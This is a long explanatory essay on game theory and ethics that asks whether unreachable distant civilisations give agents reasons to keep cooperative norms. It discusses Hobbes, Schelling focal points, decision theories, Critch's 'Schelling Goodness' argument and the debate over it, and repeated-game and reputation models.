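# Coordination with unknown distant agents as a reason to follow cooperative norms

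## Why distant strangers are a hard case for cooperation

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Much of it deals with cooperation between agents that each pursue their own goals. The usual explanations of why they cooperate work only if the agents can reach one another, for example because they will trade again next month or answer to the same courts. In a smaller and stranger literature, researchers drop that condition and ask whether intelligent beings around other stars, or so far away that no signal from them will ever arrive, could give an agent a reason to follow cooperative norms. These are shared standards of conduct, such as those against theft and deceit, that leave a group better off when its members keep to them, though each member may be tempted to break them.

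In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) argues that most goal-directed agents have reason to respect the norms that very different civilisations would all recognise. Critch's reasons are that respecting these norms gives the agents more possible partners, reduces their losses from conflict and helps their whole civilisation look worth dealing with. These agents choose actions to further their own aims, whatever those are, and need not be kind.

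### The Foole's question

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes presents the underlying puzzle through a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is called injustice, but he doubts that injustice is always against reason. He argues that breaking a covenant sometimes benefits the person who does it, and may benefit them so much that they no longer have to care about other people's blame, or even their power.

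Hobbes answered on grounds of prudence. In a hostile world nobody survives by their own strength, so everyone needs confederates. A person who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive confederates can join or stay in a society only through the other members' mistake. People do make such mistakes, but nobody can count on them, so a breach is imprudent even when it happens to turn out well.

This answer works reasonably well for neighbours, because the people the Foole cheats can find out and expel him from a group he needs in order to stay alive. It is much less clear whether it works when the injured party lives a billion light years away and does nothing to protect him. The Foole had to imagine a case in which it was "impossible to receive hurt" by the wrong, but such cases are easy to find when the victims are that far away.

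### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the Foole's temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. To defect is to take the option that benefits oneself at the expense of those who cooperate. With the payoffs in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

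| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, so defection is said to strictly dominate cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

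The usual names for the four payoffs are temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Any four numbers in that order produce the dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). With these particular numbers, players who take turns exploiting each other also do worse than players who always cooperate, because they average 2.5 instead of 3.

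The case for defecting holds even if Row knows nothing about Column's payoffs, because Row only needs to know Row's own. It also doesn't require the players to be selfish. The payoffs stand for whatever each player wants, so two agents devoted to different charities can end up defecting against each other as easily as two selfish ones.

### Finding a norm and keeping it

In a pure coordination game, nobody can gain by cheating. Suppose two people each name a positive whole number. If the numbers match, each person wins 3 points; otherwise both get nothing. Neither cares which number they match on. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2005 economics prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, reports that most people say 1, the smallest option. The number 1 is a focal point, or Schelling point. People pick a focal point when they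 try to match one another without communicating, because it stands out to all of them.

Thomas Schelling tried games of this kind on students and colleagues and described the results in *Bargaining, Communication, Limited War*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner by writing down claims in silence, and 36 of them claimed $50. People also coordinated well when their interests partly conflicted. In one game, players won money only if both said "heads" or both said "tails". Heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails reversed the amounts. Of the 22 people who would get the smaller share from heads, 15 chose it anyway. They expected their partners to choose it, and a mismatch would have left them with nothing.

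In the coordination game, Row wants to say 1 if Row expects Column to say 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, expecting Column to cooperate gives Row a reason to defect and earn 5. An agent dealing with strangers therefore has to identify a norm, which is a coordination problem, and then needs a separate reason to follow it. Critch likewise distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it. A civilisation could know that others would condemn theft, and even condemn it in public, but still steal.

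### What distance takes away

On Earth, several conditions make cooperation worthwhile. Hobbes thought the essential one was a power that could make the punishment for breaking an agreement greater than the gain. In the dilemma above, a fine of more than 2 points for defecting would be enough. Defecting would then bring less than 3 points against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did. No known authority could collect such a fine between stars.

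Repeated dealings can also enforce cooperation without police. Schelling held that many agreements are enforceable only because cheating would destroy the prospect of later ones. If a partner answers defection with defection, the cheat gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round that would otherwise have gone well. Without later rounds, even next-door neighbours can fail to cooperate. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever receives help first has no reason to return it, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. For civilisations a thousand light years apart, the reply to a defection arrives at least two thousand years after the act, and some civilisations are too far apart for any reply to arrive.

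Strangers at that distance also lack a common language, which would help them coordinate their choices as well as make promises. Schelling found that what counts as prominent depends on "time and place and who the people are". Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might head for its centre, but only people trained in mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. In another of his games, players had to pick the same letter out of five without knowing which letters their partner would profit from. 13 of 17 chose R, but they had the help of a shared signal, because one player had proposed R before the communication stopped. Civilisations that have never communicated have no such proposal to guide them.

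An agent may not know whether any distant agents exist, let alone what they want. Their wants help determine whether there is a prisoner's dilemma at all, since one exists only if each side's choice makes a difference to the other side's goals. What happens here can matter to beings who will never feel its effects if they care about places they cannot reach, for example because they want less suffering anywhere in the universe. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to cooperation across a very large universe, lists this kind of concern as a requirement.

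### Four ways an unknown agent could still matter

With those supports gone, an unknown agent could still bear on one's choice through four channels.

| Channel | What connects the two agents | Does the act cause the other's response? |
|---|---|---|
| Later contact | They meet, and the other responds to how the agent behaves towards it | Yes |
| Inspection of one's record | The other finds evidence of past conduct and decides how to treat the agent | Yes |
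| Prediction by modelling | The other works out what the agent would do from knowledge of how it reasons | No |
| Correlated decisions | The two reason alike and so tend to reach the same answer | No |

Later contact and inspection work through ordinary cause and effect, but very slowly. Inspection also covers how an agent treated third parties. Critch relies on this in suggesting that how people on Earth treat each other shapes what other civilisations, if any are observing, will later expect of them.

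Modelling is harder to classify. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, described its purest form, which is to make a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament, and see what it does. (A Newcomb problem is a puzzle about a predictor who hands out money according to a forecast of one's choice.) The replica might be a duplicate body, a pattern of bits in a computer or marks on paper, and even a poor one has some predictive value. Lewis insisted that the agent's act has no effect on the forecast, which can be true even if the forecast comes after the act. But an agent can still causally influence the model by making itself more trustworthy before the modeller gathers its information. Agents that can never exchange a signal lack even this influence, and each must infer from general considerations what the other is likely to be.

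Two agents' decisions can be correlated even if neither agent has a model of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare similar reasoners to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees one calculator's answer to a sum knows what the other will show for the same sum. Superrational cooperation, in which agents cooperate because they expect those who reason like them to do the same, relies only on this kind of correlation.

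### Three decision theories and an exact copy

Decision theorists disagree about what makes a choice good, and therefore about whether a non-causal link between agents gives any of them a reason to act. The cleanest test is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), one version makes the agent a deterministic computer program. The program and its copy receive identical inputs and are so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not tell either one what the other chose before both have chosen.

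An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act that causes the best results, and it assumes its act cannot affect the copy's choice. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields an expected 3*p* points and defecting yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Defecting is better by 1 + *p* for every value of *p*, so the agent defects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, which means 3 points, and defecting is conclusive evidence that the copy defects, which means 1 point, so this agent cooperates. An agent that follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results. Because the copy runs the same procedure, both get 3 points if the output is "cooperate"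 and 1 if it is "defect", so this agent also cooperates.

The evidential and functional agents agree here for different reasons. The evidential agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate. The functional agent reasons that the copy's act follows logically, rather than physically, from the output of a procedure they share. Nobody has fully defined this kind of logical dependence. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

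Real strangers are not exact copies of the agent. Suppose the two players' choices match with probability *q*, whichever way the agent chooses. For an evidential agent, cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Functional agents can also take partial similarity into account. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has an example with an 80 per cent correlation, at which, with the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. A functional agent defects against an opponent whose decisions have no such link to its own. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Lewis calculated a threshold of 50.05 per cent for a game in which taking a thousand dollars for oneself costs the other player a million. But nobody has a way to measure *q* for a civilisation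 that nobody has observed.

Lewis thought defecting was rational however alike the players are, because neither player's choice affects the other's. Carlsmith finds it crazy to defect against an exact copy, since the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0 cannot occur. Philosophers still defend both views. This disagreement matters in practice because, at the moment of choosing, a causal decision theorist can be persuaded by arguments from later contact or inspection of the record, but not by arguments from modelling or correlation.

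### Keeping a norm as a means

All of this concerns agents that follow a norm because it benefits them. Hobbes distinguished such people from the just. He called a person who avoids wrongdoing out of fear or for benefit guiltless, but held that a just person scorns to owe a comfortable life to fraud or broken promises.

An agent that values a norm for itself has different payoffs in the dilemma. Suppose Row minds defecting as much as losing 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Row therefore cooperates whatever Column does, even without outside enforcement. An agent that keeps the norm only as a means also cooperates while that serves its goals, but stops when it expects that nobody will meet it, read its record, model it or decide as it does. An argument from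 distant agents is needed only for an agent whose payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0 after everything it cares about has been counted.

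## The argument from norms that any civilisation could work out

The most direct argument aimed at such an agent is Andrew Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, published on the forum LessWrong on 28 February 2026. Critch, a researcher whose interests include games between programs that can read each other's code, argues that beings with no shared history could all work out the same answer to certain moral questions. He then gives reasons for an agent with its own goals to act on those answers. Most of the essay is about working out the answers. It gives much less space to the reasons to act on them, which would matter most to an agent facing payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

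In Critch's terms, stealing is "Schelling-bad" for a population if most of its members would call it bad when they had to choose between "good" and "bad" and were all trying to give the same answer. This is a prediction about what they would say, and Critch is explicit that it doesn't make stealing bad. He also doesn't claim that every being disapproves of it. The verdicts are pro tanto, meaning that they count for or against an act to some extent without settling whether to do it. On this reading, "lying is bad" means that a lie counts against a plan, though the plan may still be worth carrying out.

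### Three meetings in Paris

The argument starts from Schelling's work on focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He traces most focal points to some kind of prominence but thinks uniqueness is just as essential. When he gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads each chose a different one. He also thinks finding a focal point takes imagination as much as logic, because the clue may come from analogy, precedent, symmetry or what the players know about each other.

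Critch uses a familiar puzzle in which two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow in the daytime but have not chosen a place or an hour. In Version A, one of them has lost their phone and computer and doesn't know whether the other has sent directions. In Version B, the phone network and the internet are down all over Paris, and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Critch expects readers to pick the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but to feel much surer of it in Version B, because there the other person must be guessing too, whereas in Version A they might be waiting at an address they sent in an unread message.

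Version C adds ten people chosen at random from everyone alive in 2026. All of them try to go where the largest group will be, and this is also common knowledge. Critch thinks most readers will feel even more confident, because crowds are often easier to predict than individuals. For example, anyone can predict a traffic jam on the Bay Bridge tomorrow without knowing who will be stuck in it.

Critch draws four ingredients of successful convergence from these cases. The players share some background, so the same options look obvious to all of them. They think about what the others will choose and what the others expect. They all intend to match, so everyone moves to an option that starts slightly ahead, and it ends up far ahead. Finally, having more players makes the most popular choice easier to predict.

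### Why more players help

Critch calls this effect of numbers the Schelling participation effect, and he regards its use on moral questions as the essay's main new idea. It matters because a wrong guess means a wasted walk across Paris. If there are only two plausible meeting places and each stranger independently picks the Eiffel Tower with a probability of 60 per cent, going there to meet one stranger works 60 per cent of the time. With 11 strangers, the majority goes to the tower about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 strangers about 98 per cent. Someone who will make the trip only if the chance of success is above 70 per cent therefore stays at home when there is one stranger but goes when there are 11. The others reason the same way, so more of them go, which raises everyone's confidence further. Critch adds that this loop starts only if people already have some minimum confidence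 in the leading option. He says he has tried such questions on groups of various sizes, though he reports no figures.

The calculation assumes that the walker knows which option most strangers prefer. If 60 per cent of them prefer Notre-Dame, a large crowd will almost certainly favour it over the tower. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that most strangers lean towards the tower can never be more than about 80 per cent sure of meeting the crowd there, however large it gets. Extra players remove chance variation, but not uncertainty about what the population prefers. That uncertainty is greater for other civilisations, because nobody has met a member of one, whereas visitors to Paris know a lot about other humans.

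Even among humans, the most common answer varies with time and place. The American Economic Association describes how many of Schelling's students, given the same puzzle about New York, chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling explained the choice in *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Steelman. He was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England went to men's or women's colleges. Couples met in New York, and their trains all came into Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer when he asked them. Schelling expected most people to choose the Eiffel Tower in Paris, as Critch does. But a reader who had lived most of their life in Paris commented under Critch's essay that they had first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, which has the point from which France measures road distances.

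Schelling got the idea from a road trip on which he and two friends lost each other in San Antonio. Afterwards each worked out alone where they should meet if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office. They had good general criteria, such as a place that every city has exactly one of, but Schelling told Steelman that the town hall and the main police station also met them. Each chose the post office because all three had asked their mothers to send letters to post offices along the route. Civilisations that have never met share no experience like this, so Critch needs a clue that any civilisation would have just by being one.

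### From a meeting place to a moral verdict

Critch defines a Schelling version, *S(P,Q)*, of any multiple-choice question *Q* for a population *P*. It is the question of which answer would be most common in *P* if its members answered separately, with little or no communication, and if it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer. People might hesitate over "Is Asia big?" because they don't know what to compare it with, but they would hesitate much less over which answer everyone would pick if everyone were trying to agree.

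The cosmic version of a question, *C(Q)*, is *S(G,Q)*, where *G* is a "cosmically general" population of all plausible kinds of intelligent civilisation and their members. A cosmic Schelling norm is the answer to the cosmic version of a "good or bad?" question. Such an answer can exist without any alien taking part in a survey. Critch describes it as a real answer to a real question about a hypothetical situation, in the way that someone on a cliff path can correctly judge that they would drown if they fell. He therefore only has to predict what distant beings would say if they were trying to agree, without showing that they actually are.

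On his account, the members of *G* all belong to civilisations that survived and grew. If a short argument shows that a norm helps civilisations do this, each member can find the argument and expect the others to find it too. The argument can therefore serve as a focal point, as the Eiffel Tower does for people trying to meet in Paris.

### The case against stealing

Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines without reference to money or law. To steal is to violate the resource boundaries of an agent capable of coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The definition leaves out stable predation and parasitism, because those are patterns of control that can be anticipated. Critch then argues in five steps:

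1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad". Anything with plans and resources needs some of them to stay where they are, and theft disrupts that. Even a simple cell has to keep its biochemical pathways from interfering with one another too much.
2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good". If a civilisation openly encouraged theft, each part of it would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies from every other part. The exceptions are civilisations with no separate parts, or ones that mean something else by the word.
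3. This difference is easy to notice, because the case against stealing is short and general and the case for it needs special assumptions.
4. Beings who are trying to match one another's answers will notice the difference, expect others to notice it, and settle on the side with the simple argument.
5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer, and so the cosmic Schelling answer.

An obvious objection is that the conclusion follows from the definition, since almost anyone would call a disruptive act without permission bad. Critch largely accepts this. He wants the starting argument to be nearly trivial, because only a nearly trivial argument could occur to everyone. He is interested in how much more confident people can be about the matched answer than about the plain one.

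That is a fair reply, but it leaves the norm with little content. Critch says that it doesn't presuppose any system of property, and that even a fully communal society needs stable expectations about access. So the norm doesn't settle which of two civilisations controls a particular asteroid, and both could sincerely condemn theft while accusing each other of it. Schelling described a game about this problem, in which two commanders each wanted as much land as possible without a fight and had to choose a front line without communicating. He reports that 14 of 22 players on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew the line along the river on the map. Without that river, their wish to avoid a clash would have helped them little. Schelling also points out that focal outcomes of this kind are fairly arbitrary and often not particularly fair.

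Critch applies the same five steps to what he calls Pareto-positive trade, an exchange that helps each side survive, grow or reproduce. Resources rarely start where they are most useful, so some exchange will almost always help. It's hard to see how a civilisation that discouraged all such exchanges would survive. Trade can harm third parties, which is one reason the verdict is only pro tanto.

The method soon stops giving clear answers as the questions get harder. Critch guesses that it is cosmically Schelling-bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man, but he is less sure how to argue for this because sex and maleness depend on the biology of one species. The norms he is confident about concern lying, stealing, killing, honesty, trade and healing.

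### When the simple argument gives the wrong answer

Critch gives an example in which looking for the simplest argument fails. Suppose the cosmic population divides as follows on whether some act is good or bad.

| Share of the population | Plain answer | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
| 70% | Good | Complex |

In an ordinary poll, "good" wins by 80 per cent to 20. The result is less obvious when everyone is trying to match each other's answers. Critch thinks there is a case for "good" if the more successful civilisations are also better at understanding norms. But people on Earth who couldn't follow the complex reason would probably guess "bad", because they would see only the simple reasons, among which "bad" leads by two to one.

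The civilisations with the complex reason have a problem too, because each has to judge whether the others have found it. Suppose that everyone with a simple reason answers "bad", because "bad" leads among the reasons they can see. Of the 70 per cent with the complex reason, suppose a fraction *s* stays with "good" and the rest switch to "bad" for fear of being left alone. "Good" then gets 0.7*s* of the answers and wins only if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. "Good" wins with 70 per cent if they all trust one another to stay, but if none of them does, everyone answers "bad", even though four in five would have said "good" if asked only for their opinion.

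Schelling saw something similar on a small scale. He told pairs of players that one earned $100 a year and the other $150, and that they had to split a $25 tax without talking. Most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. In another version, Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, and most players chose an even split. They still had the income figures, but could no longer count on their partners to use them.

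Much larger civilisations might know a long argument in favour of stealing that nobody here could follow. Critch admits he has not ruled this out. He speculates that one might prove something by induction on the length of arguments, but doesn't offer a proof. For now, confidence in "stealing is bad" has to rest on the failure of simple arguments against it.

### Stealing from outsiders

Critch uses the idea of scale invariance to answer the objection that a civilisation might do well by robbing its neighbours, as a thief can by stealing. A norm is scale-invariant if it helps at every level of organisation: among the members of a group, among groups, among groups of groups, and so on. If A robs B, A gains, but a norm that encouraged such robberies would leave A and B worse off as a pair. Larger civilisations make up more of the cosmic population, so norms that help small groups combine into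 large ones should have more supporters in that population. Critch adds that, other things being equal, a future encounter is more likely to be with a large civilisation than with a small one.

The first objection in the comments under Critch's essay was that he had merged two questions. A civilisation that robbed only outsiders would more naturally ask about insiders and outsiders separately, and might expect the answers "stealing from the in-group is bad" and "stealing from the out-group is good". Critch replied that stealing between groups is just stealing one level up, where the groups are members of a larger system that can gain from trade or be destroyed by internal strife. A civilisation of raiders could follow this argument and give the right Schelling answer even if it went on raiding. He conceded that, if asked whether it is better to steal from the out-group or the in-group, the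 cosmic population might well say the out-group, since groups deal with outsiders less often. He wasn't confident even of that, because he didn't know how often such thefts would start wars.

The objector found the scale argument plausible but pointed out that law enforcement gets harder as the groups get bigger, which makes conflict between tribes or nations harder to escape than conflict between people. The objector also doubted that most civilisations look for arrangements that would benefit everyone. They might instead proceed haphazardly until they find customs that work just well enough.

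This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Norms against theft among cells or citizens could spread because organisms and societies that kept internal order outlasted those that didn't. For the same process to favour honesty between civilisations, there would have to be many societies of civilisations, some more orderly than others, and enough time for the orderly ones to grow. Critch thinks such meta-civilisations would have norms against invasion, and says invasions probably happen anyway. If civilisations mostly live and die alone, there has been no selection at that level. Wei Dai, another commenter, raised the more basic doubt of whether stealing would even be a prominent moral question for some civilisations.

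Another reader asked about civilisations that have no causal contact with each other, and wasn't sure that Critch had given any argument for calling stealing "bad" rather than "good" in that case. Without contact, nobody can take another's goods, so stealing would have to mean something looser, perhaps using local resources in a way that the distant party has reason to object to. The reader hoped that successful civilisations would extend the norms they had learned from dealing with real neighbours. The reader thought this more likely if larger scales of coordination were still to come, and if power were widely spread rather than held by, say, one company that had taken over the world.

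Critch agreed, and he expects that people will eventually settle on a notion of causation based on computation, after which the line between causal and non-causal cases will stop mattering for morality. Someone asked in a follow-up comment whether there is any active selection for this among civilisations that survive and grow. There appears to be none. A civilisation that respects its neighbours' boundaries gets trade and peace in return, which may help it grow. It gets no such return from respecting strangers it can never affect, so the first of Critch's five steps has no obvious counterpart in that case. The norm might still spread as a by-product of habits that are useful locally, as the reader hoped, but a civilisation could also learn to tell the two cases apart.

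### Knowing the norm and keeping it

Even if Critch is right about what everyone would say, people can recognise a norm without following it. He grew up around communities where anyone trying to match their neighbours' answers on a survey would have called premarital sex bad, though most people there were having it.

In Critch's more extreme cosmic example, about 1 per cent of the population adheres somewhat to the norm "X is good" and gains a little from it, about 99 per cent has no norm on the matter, and almost nobody holds that X is bad. Critch thinks "X is good" could be the cosmic Schelling answer even with so few adherents, if it is easy enough to see that it is more useful than "X is bad".

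Critch's three reasons for acting on the norms, beyond recognising them, are more partners, smaller losses from conflict and a better reputation for Earth. The losses include those from retaliation and from ongoing hostility with beings who would otherwise have cooperated. Others might filter out a civilisation with a bad reputation as noise or contain it as a danger. Critch claims only that these reasons make a fairly strong case for at least considering the norms.

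All three depend on somebody responding. Let *c* be what the agent gives up by keeping a norm, *b* what it would gain from a partner's cooperation, and *p* the probability that keeping the norm wins this cooperation. Winning it requires a partner who exists, learns how the agent behaved and treats it better as a result. The agent benefits from keeping the norm if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cheating a cooperator brings 2 extra points. If a later partner would be worth 100 points, the agent should refrain from cheating only if *p* is above 2 per cent. The agent can infer from the Schelling answer what conduct a partner would probably look for, but not whether anyone is looking.

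It also doesn't show how a partner would react. If only the 1 per cent of civilisations that adhere to a norm reward others for keeping it, then *p* is at most 1 per cent for an encounter with one random civilisation, and the agent in this example cheats. That may be too pessimistic, because a civilisation of thieves could still prefer honest trading partners, who are easier to deal with, though also easier to rob. Thieves and honest traders would give the same answer about what everyone would say, so Critch's argument can't settle which of these considerations matters more.

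Another difficulty with the argument from Earth's reputation is that everyone shares that reputation. A person who gives up the gains from cheating bears the whole loss alone but improves how Earth looks only slightly, so people face a prisoner's dilemma with billions of players. The argument is stronger for a government, or for anyone else whose conduct makes up a noticeable part of what an observer would see.

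In replies to commenters, Critch suggests where the responding partners might come from. He thinks it reasonably likely that a civilisation originating on Earth will eventually meet alien life, and also reasonably likely that someone is already watching, because Earth may be inside a simulation or what he calls a vivarium, a world built to house living things rather than to imitate another world. He labels both ideas as speculation and gives no numbers for either. In both cases the partner would respond to what it had seen, so even a causal decision theorist could accept the argument if *p* were large enough. Critch also mentions that distant beings might reason about Earth without observing it. He discusses this in his earlier essay on *acausal normalcy* (2023), where he argues that writing proofs about another agent takes far less computation than simulating it.

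### Habryka's question

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, applied the method to itself by imagining that one asked the cosmic population whether to act on one's own sense of morality or on the cosmic Schelling answer. He thought the Schelling answer would be to act on one's own morality, because the argument for that is simpler. He also saw no present need to coordinate with other cosmic civilisations, and didn't understand what he was supposed to do with the concept. He already wanted to act on his morality, all things considered, which sometimes means following an easily identified focal point and sometimes means pursuing his own interests.

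Critch said that this sounded healthy, and asked whether Habryka was questioning the use of cosmic norms as the only guide to behaviour or the point of considering them at all. Habryka meant the latter. Critch answered that leaving them out would ignore something that belongs in "everything", and that they might bear on very large events, such as meetings with other civilisations, with distant offshoots of this one, or with whoever runs the simulation if there is one. He also suggested that Habryka might find the operator *S(P,Q)* more useful with *P* set to something smaller than the cosmos, such as a group he belonged to, or even the competing parts of his own mind.

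The reply answers the charge that the concept is useless, but it doesn't refute most of Habryka's position. An agent that weighs everything will give some weight to possible distant partners, but how much depends on *p* and *b*. In ordinary life, an agent also has plenty of nearer reasons not to steal. Critch describes the cosmic part as an additional nudge. It could change a decision only where the nearer reasons are absent or nearly balanced, for example when an agent is sure that nobody on Earth will ever find out.

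A third participant then commented that Habryka seemed to agree it could matter a great deal to be a good citizen among civilisations, but to think this could wait until humanity was through its "acute risk period", the stretch in which it might destroy itself. The commenter took Critch to think that conduct during that period mattered more than Habryka allowed. Critch declined to argue that it was the stronger consideration, saying that was a harder question. He would argue hard only against giving it no weight.

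He also listed effects he expects this century if people give some attention to scale-invariant norms. Humanity and AI would be less likely to enter a mutually destructive conflict, groups of humans would be less likely to fight needless wars with AI, and anyone running a simulation of Earth would be less likely to shut it down. Only the last effect involves an outside observer. The first two are reasons for agents who already share a planet to get along, and they would hold equally well if the rest of the universe were empty.

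Whether waiting does any harm depends on how a distant partner would learn about Earth. If it will judge people by how they behave when it arrives, they can put survival first and behave better later, since a civilisation that dies in the meantime will have no partners. If it will read the record, it will see what people did in the dangerous years. A careful reader might even learn the most from those years, because keeping a promise is easy when nothing is at stake. But danger also raises *c*. Telling an ally the truth usually takes little sacrifice, so even a very small chance of an observer could justify it. A norm that noticeably lowered the odds of survival would need a much larger *p*, and Critch gives no estimate of *p*.

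## Reputation and the cost of conflict between agents who may meet

Of all the partners who might respond to an agent's conduct, economists know most about those it will deal with again.

### Dealing with the same partner again

Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed last round. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. It is low if the players are impatient or if the game may well end before the next round. Both players use a strategy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

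Let T, R and P stand for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who values the next round at least half as much as this one gains nothing by cheating. The threat is also credible, because the best reply to someone who will always defect is to defect.

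Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives a general form of this condition and points out that it doesn't get harder to meet as the group grows, provided everyone sees what everyone else does. But meeting the condition means only that cooperation can last once it exists. Even two very patient players will go on defecting if they expect each other to defect, so they still need something like Critch's focal points to settle on cooperation.

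Rounds take longer when agents are farther apart. A round between civilisations 500 light years apart lasts at least 1,000 years, because a signal takes at least 500 years each way. For δ, the discount factor per round, to be at least 0.5, the yearly discount rate must be below about 0.07 per cent.

| Delay before the cheat feels the reply | Highest yearly discount rate that sustains cooperation |
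|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 2 million years | 0.000035% |

A perfectly patient agent can still exceed these limits, because the discount rate also includes the risk that one side dies out or loses interest. If such an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing the relationship, it has only a 37 per cent chance of still having it after 1,000 years, so it should cheat.

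Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to govern space, describes the longest of these delays. Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agree that each will spend resources on what the other values. Earl learns 2 million years later that Andy never did his part. Earl can stop then, but Andy has already had 2 million years of benefit, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. The essay concludes that a system that relies on punishment across millions of light years is bound to fail. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI "nightwatchman" to enforce a few rules on the spot. This might work for colonies with a common origin, but nobody could install one in a civilisation that arose independently.

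### Strangers who never meet twice

Cooperation can survive even if no two agents expect to meet again, because other members of the community can punish defection. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that this can work even when members don't recognise one another and each knows only what has happened to it personally. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Defection therefore spreads through the community until it harms the agent that first cheated.

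The number of players defecting roughly doubles with each round at first, so defection reaches a large part of a population of a million in about 20 rounds. One difficulty is that a player who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread. Glenn Ellison solved this in 1994 by making the punishment milder, for example by having everyone return to cooperation from time to time. This also prevents one mistake from permanently ending cooperation in the community.

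These results can break down if some players always defect, and it would be surprising if no civilisation anywhere did. Wolitzky reports a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, for the case where each player has a small fixed chance of being a type that always defects. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the other players are. This happens because one more defector barely changes how the population behaves, so a rational player can imitate the defectors and go almost unpunished.

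Gossip helps when each pair of partners meets only rarely, because recognising one's partners doesn't then solve the problem. Partners can tell each other how everyone else has behaved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* mentions the medieval Maghribi traders, who did business through agents overseas, as an example of community enforcement on Earth. Those traders belonged to one community and could pass on news about a dishonest agent. Civilisations would need an equivalent way to share news, and enough of a shared language to use it.

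### Helping those who have helped others

In what biologists call indirect reciprocity, an agent helps someone and a third party helps it in return. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* with donors who can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Helping raises the donor's public score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player's strategy sets the minimum score a recipient needs to get its help.

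In one simulation, 100 players averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation, with *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.1. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, everyone helped anyone whose score was at least 0, although hardly anyone met the same partner twice. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutations, cooperation was no longer permanent. Unconditional helpers gradually replaced the players who checked scores, which let defectors back in, and the cycle repeated.

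They also derived that cooperation requires the chance of knowing a partner's score to exceed *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, donors must be able to find out the scores of more than one recipient in ten. This looks achievable for neighbours but very demanding for civilisations that have barely detected each other, unless the benefits far exceed the costs.

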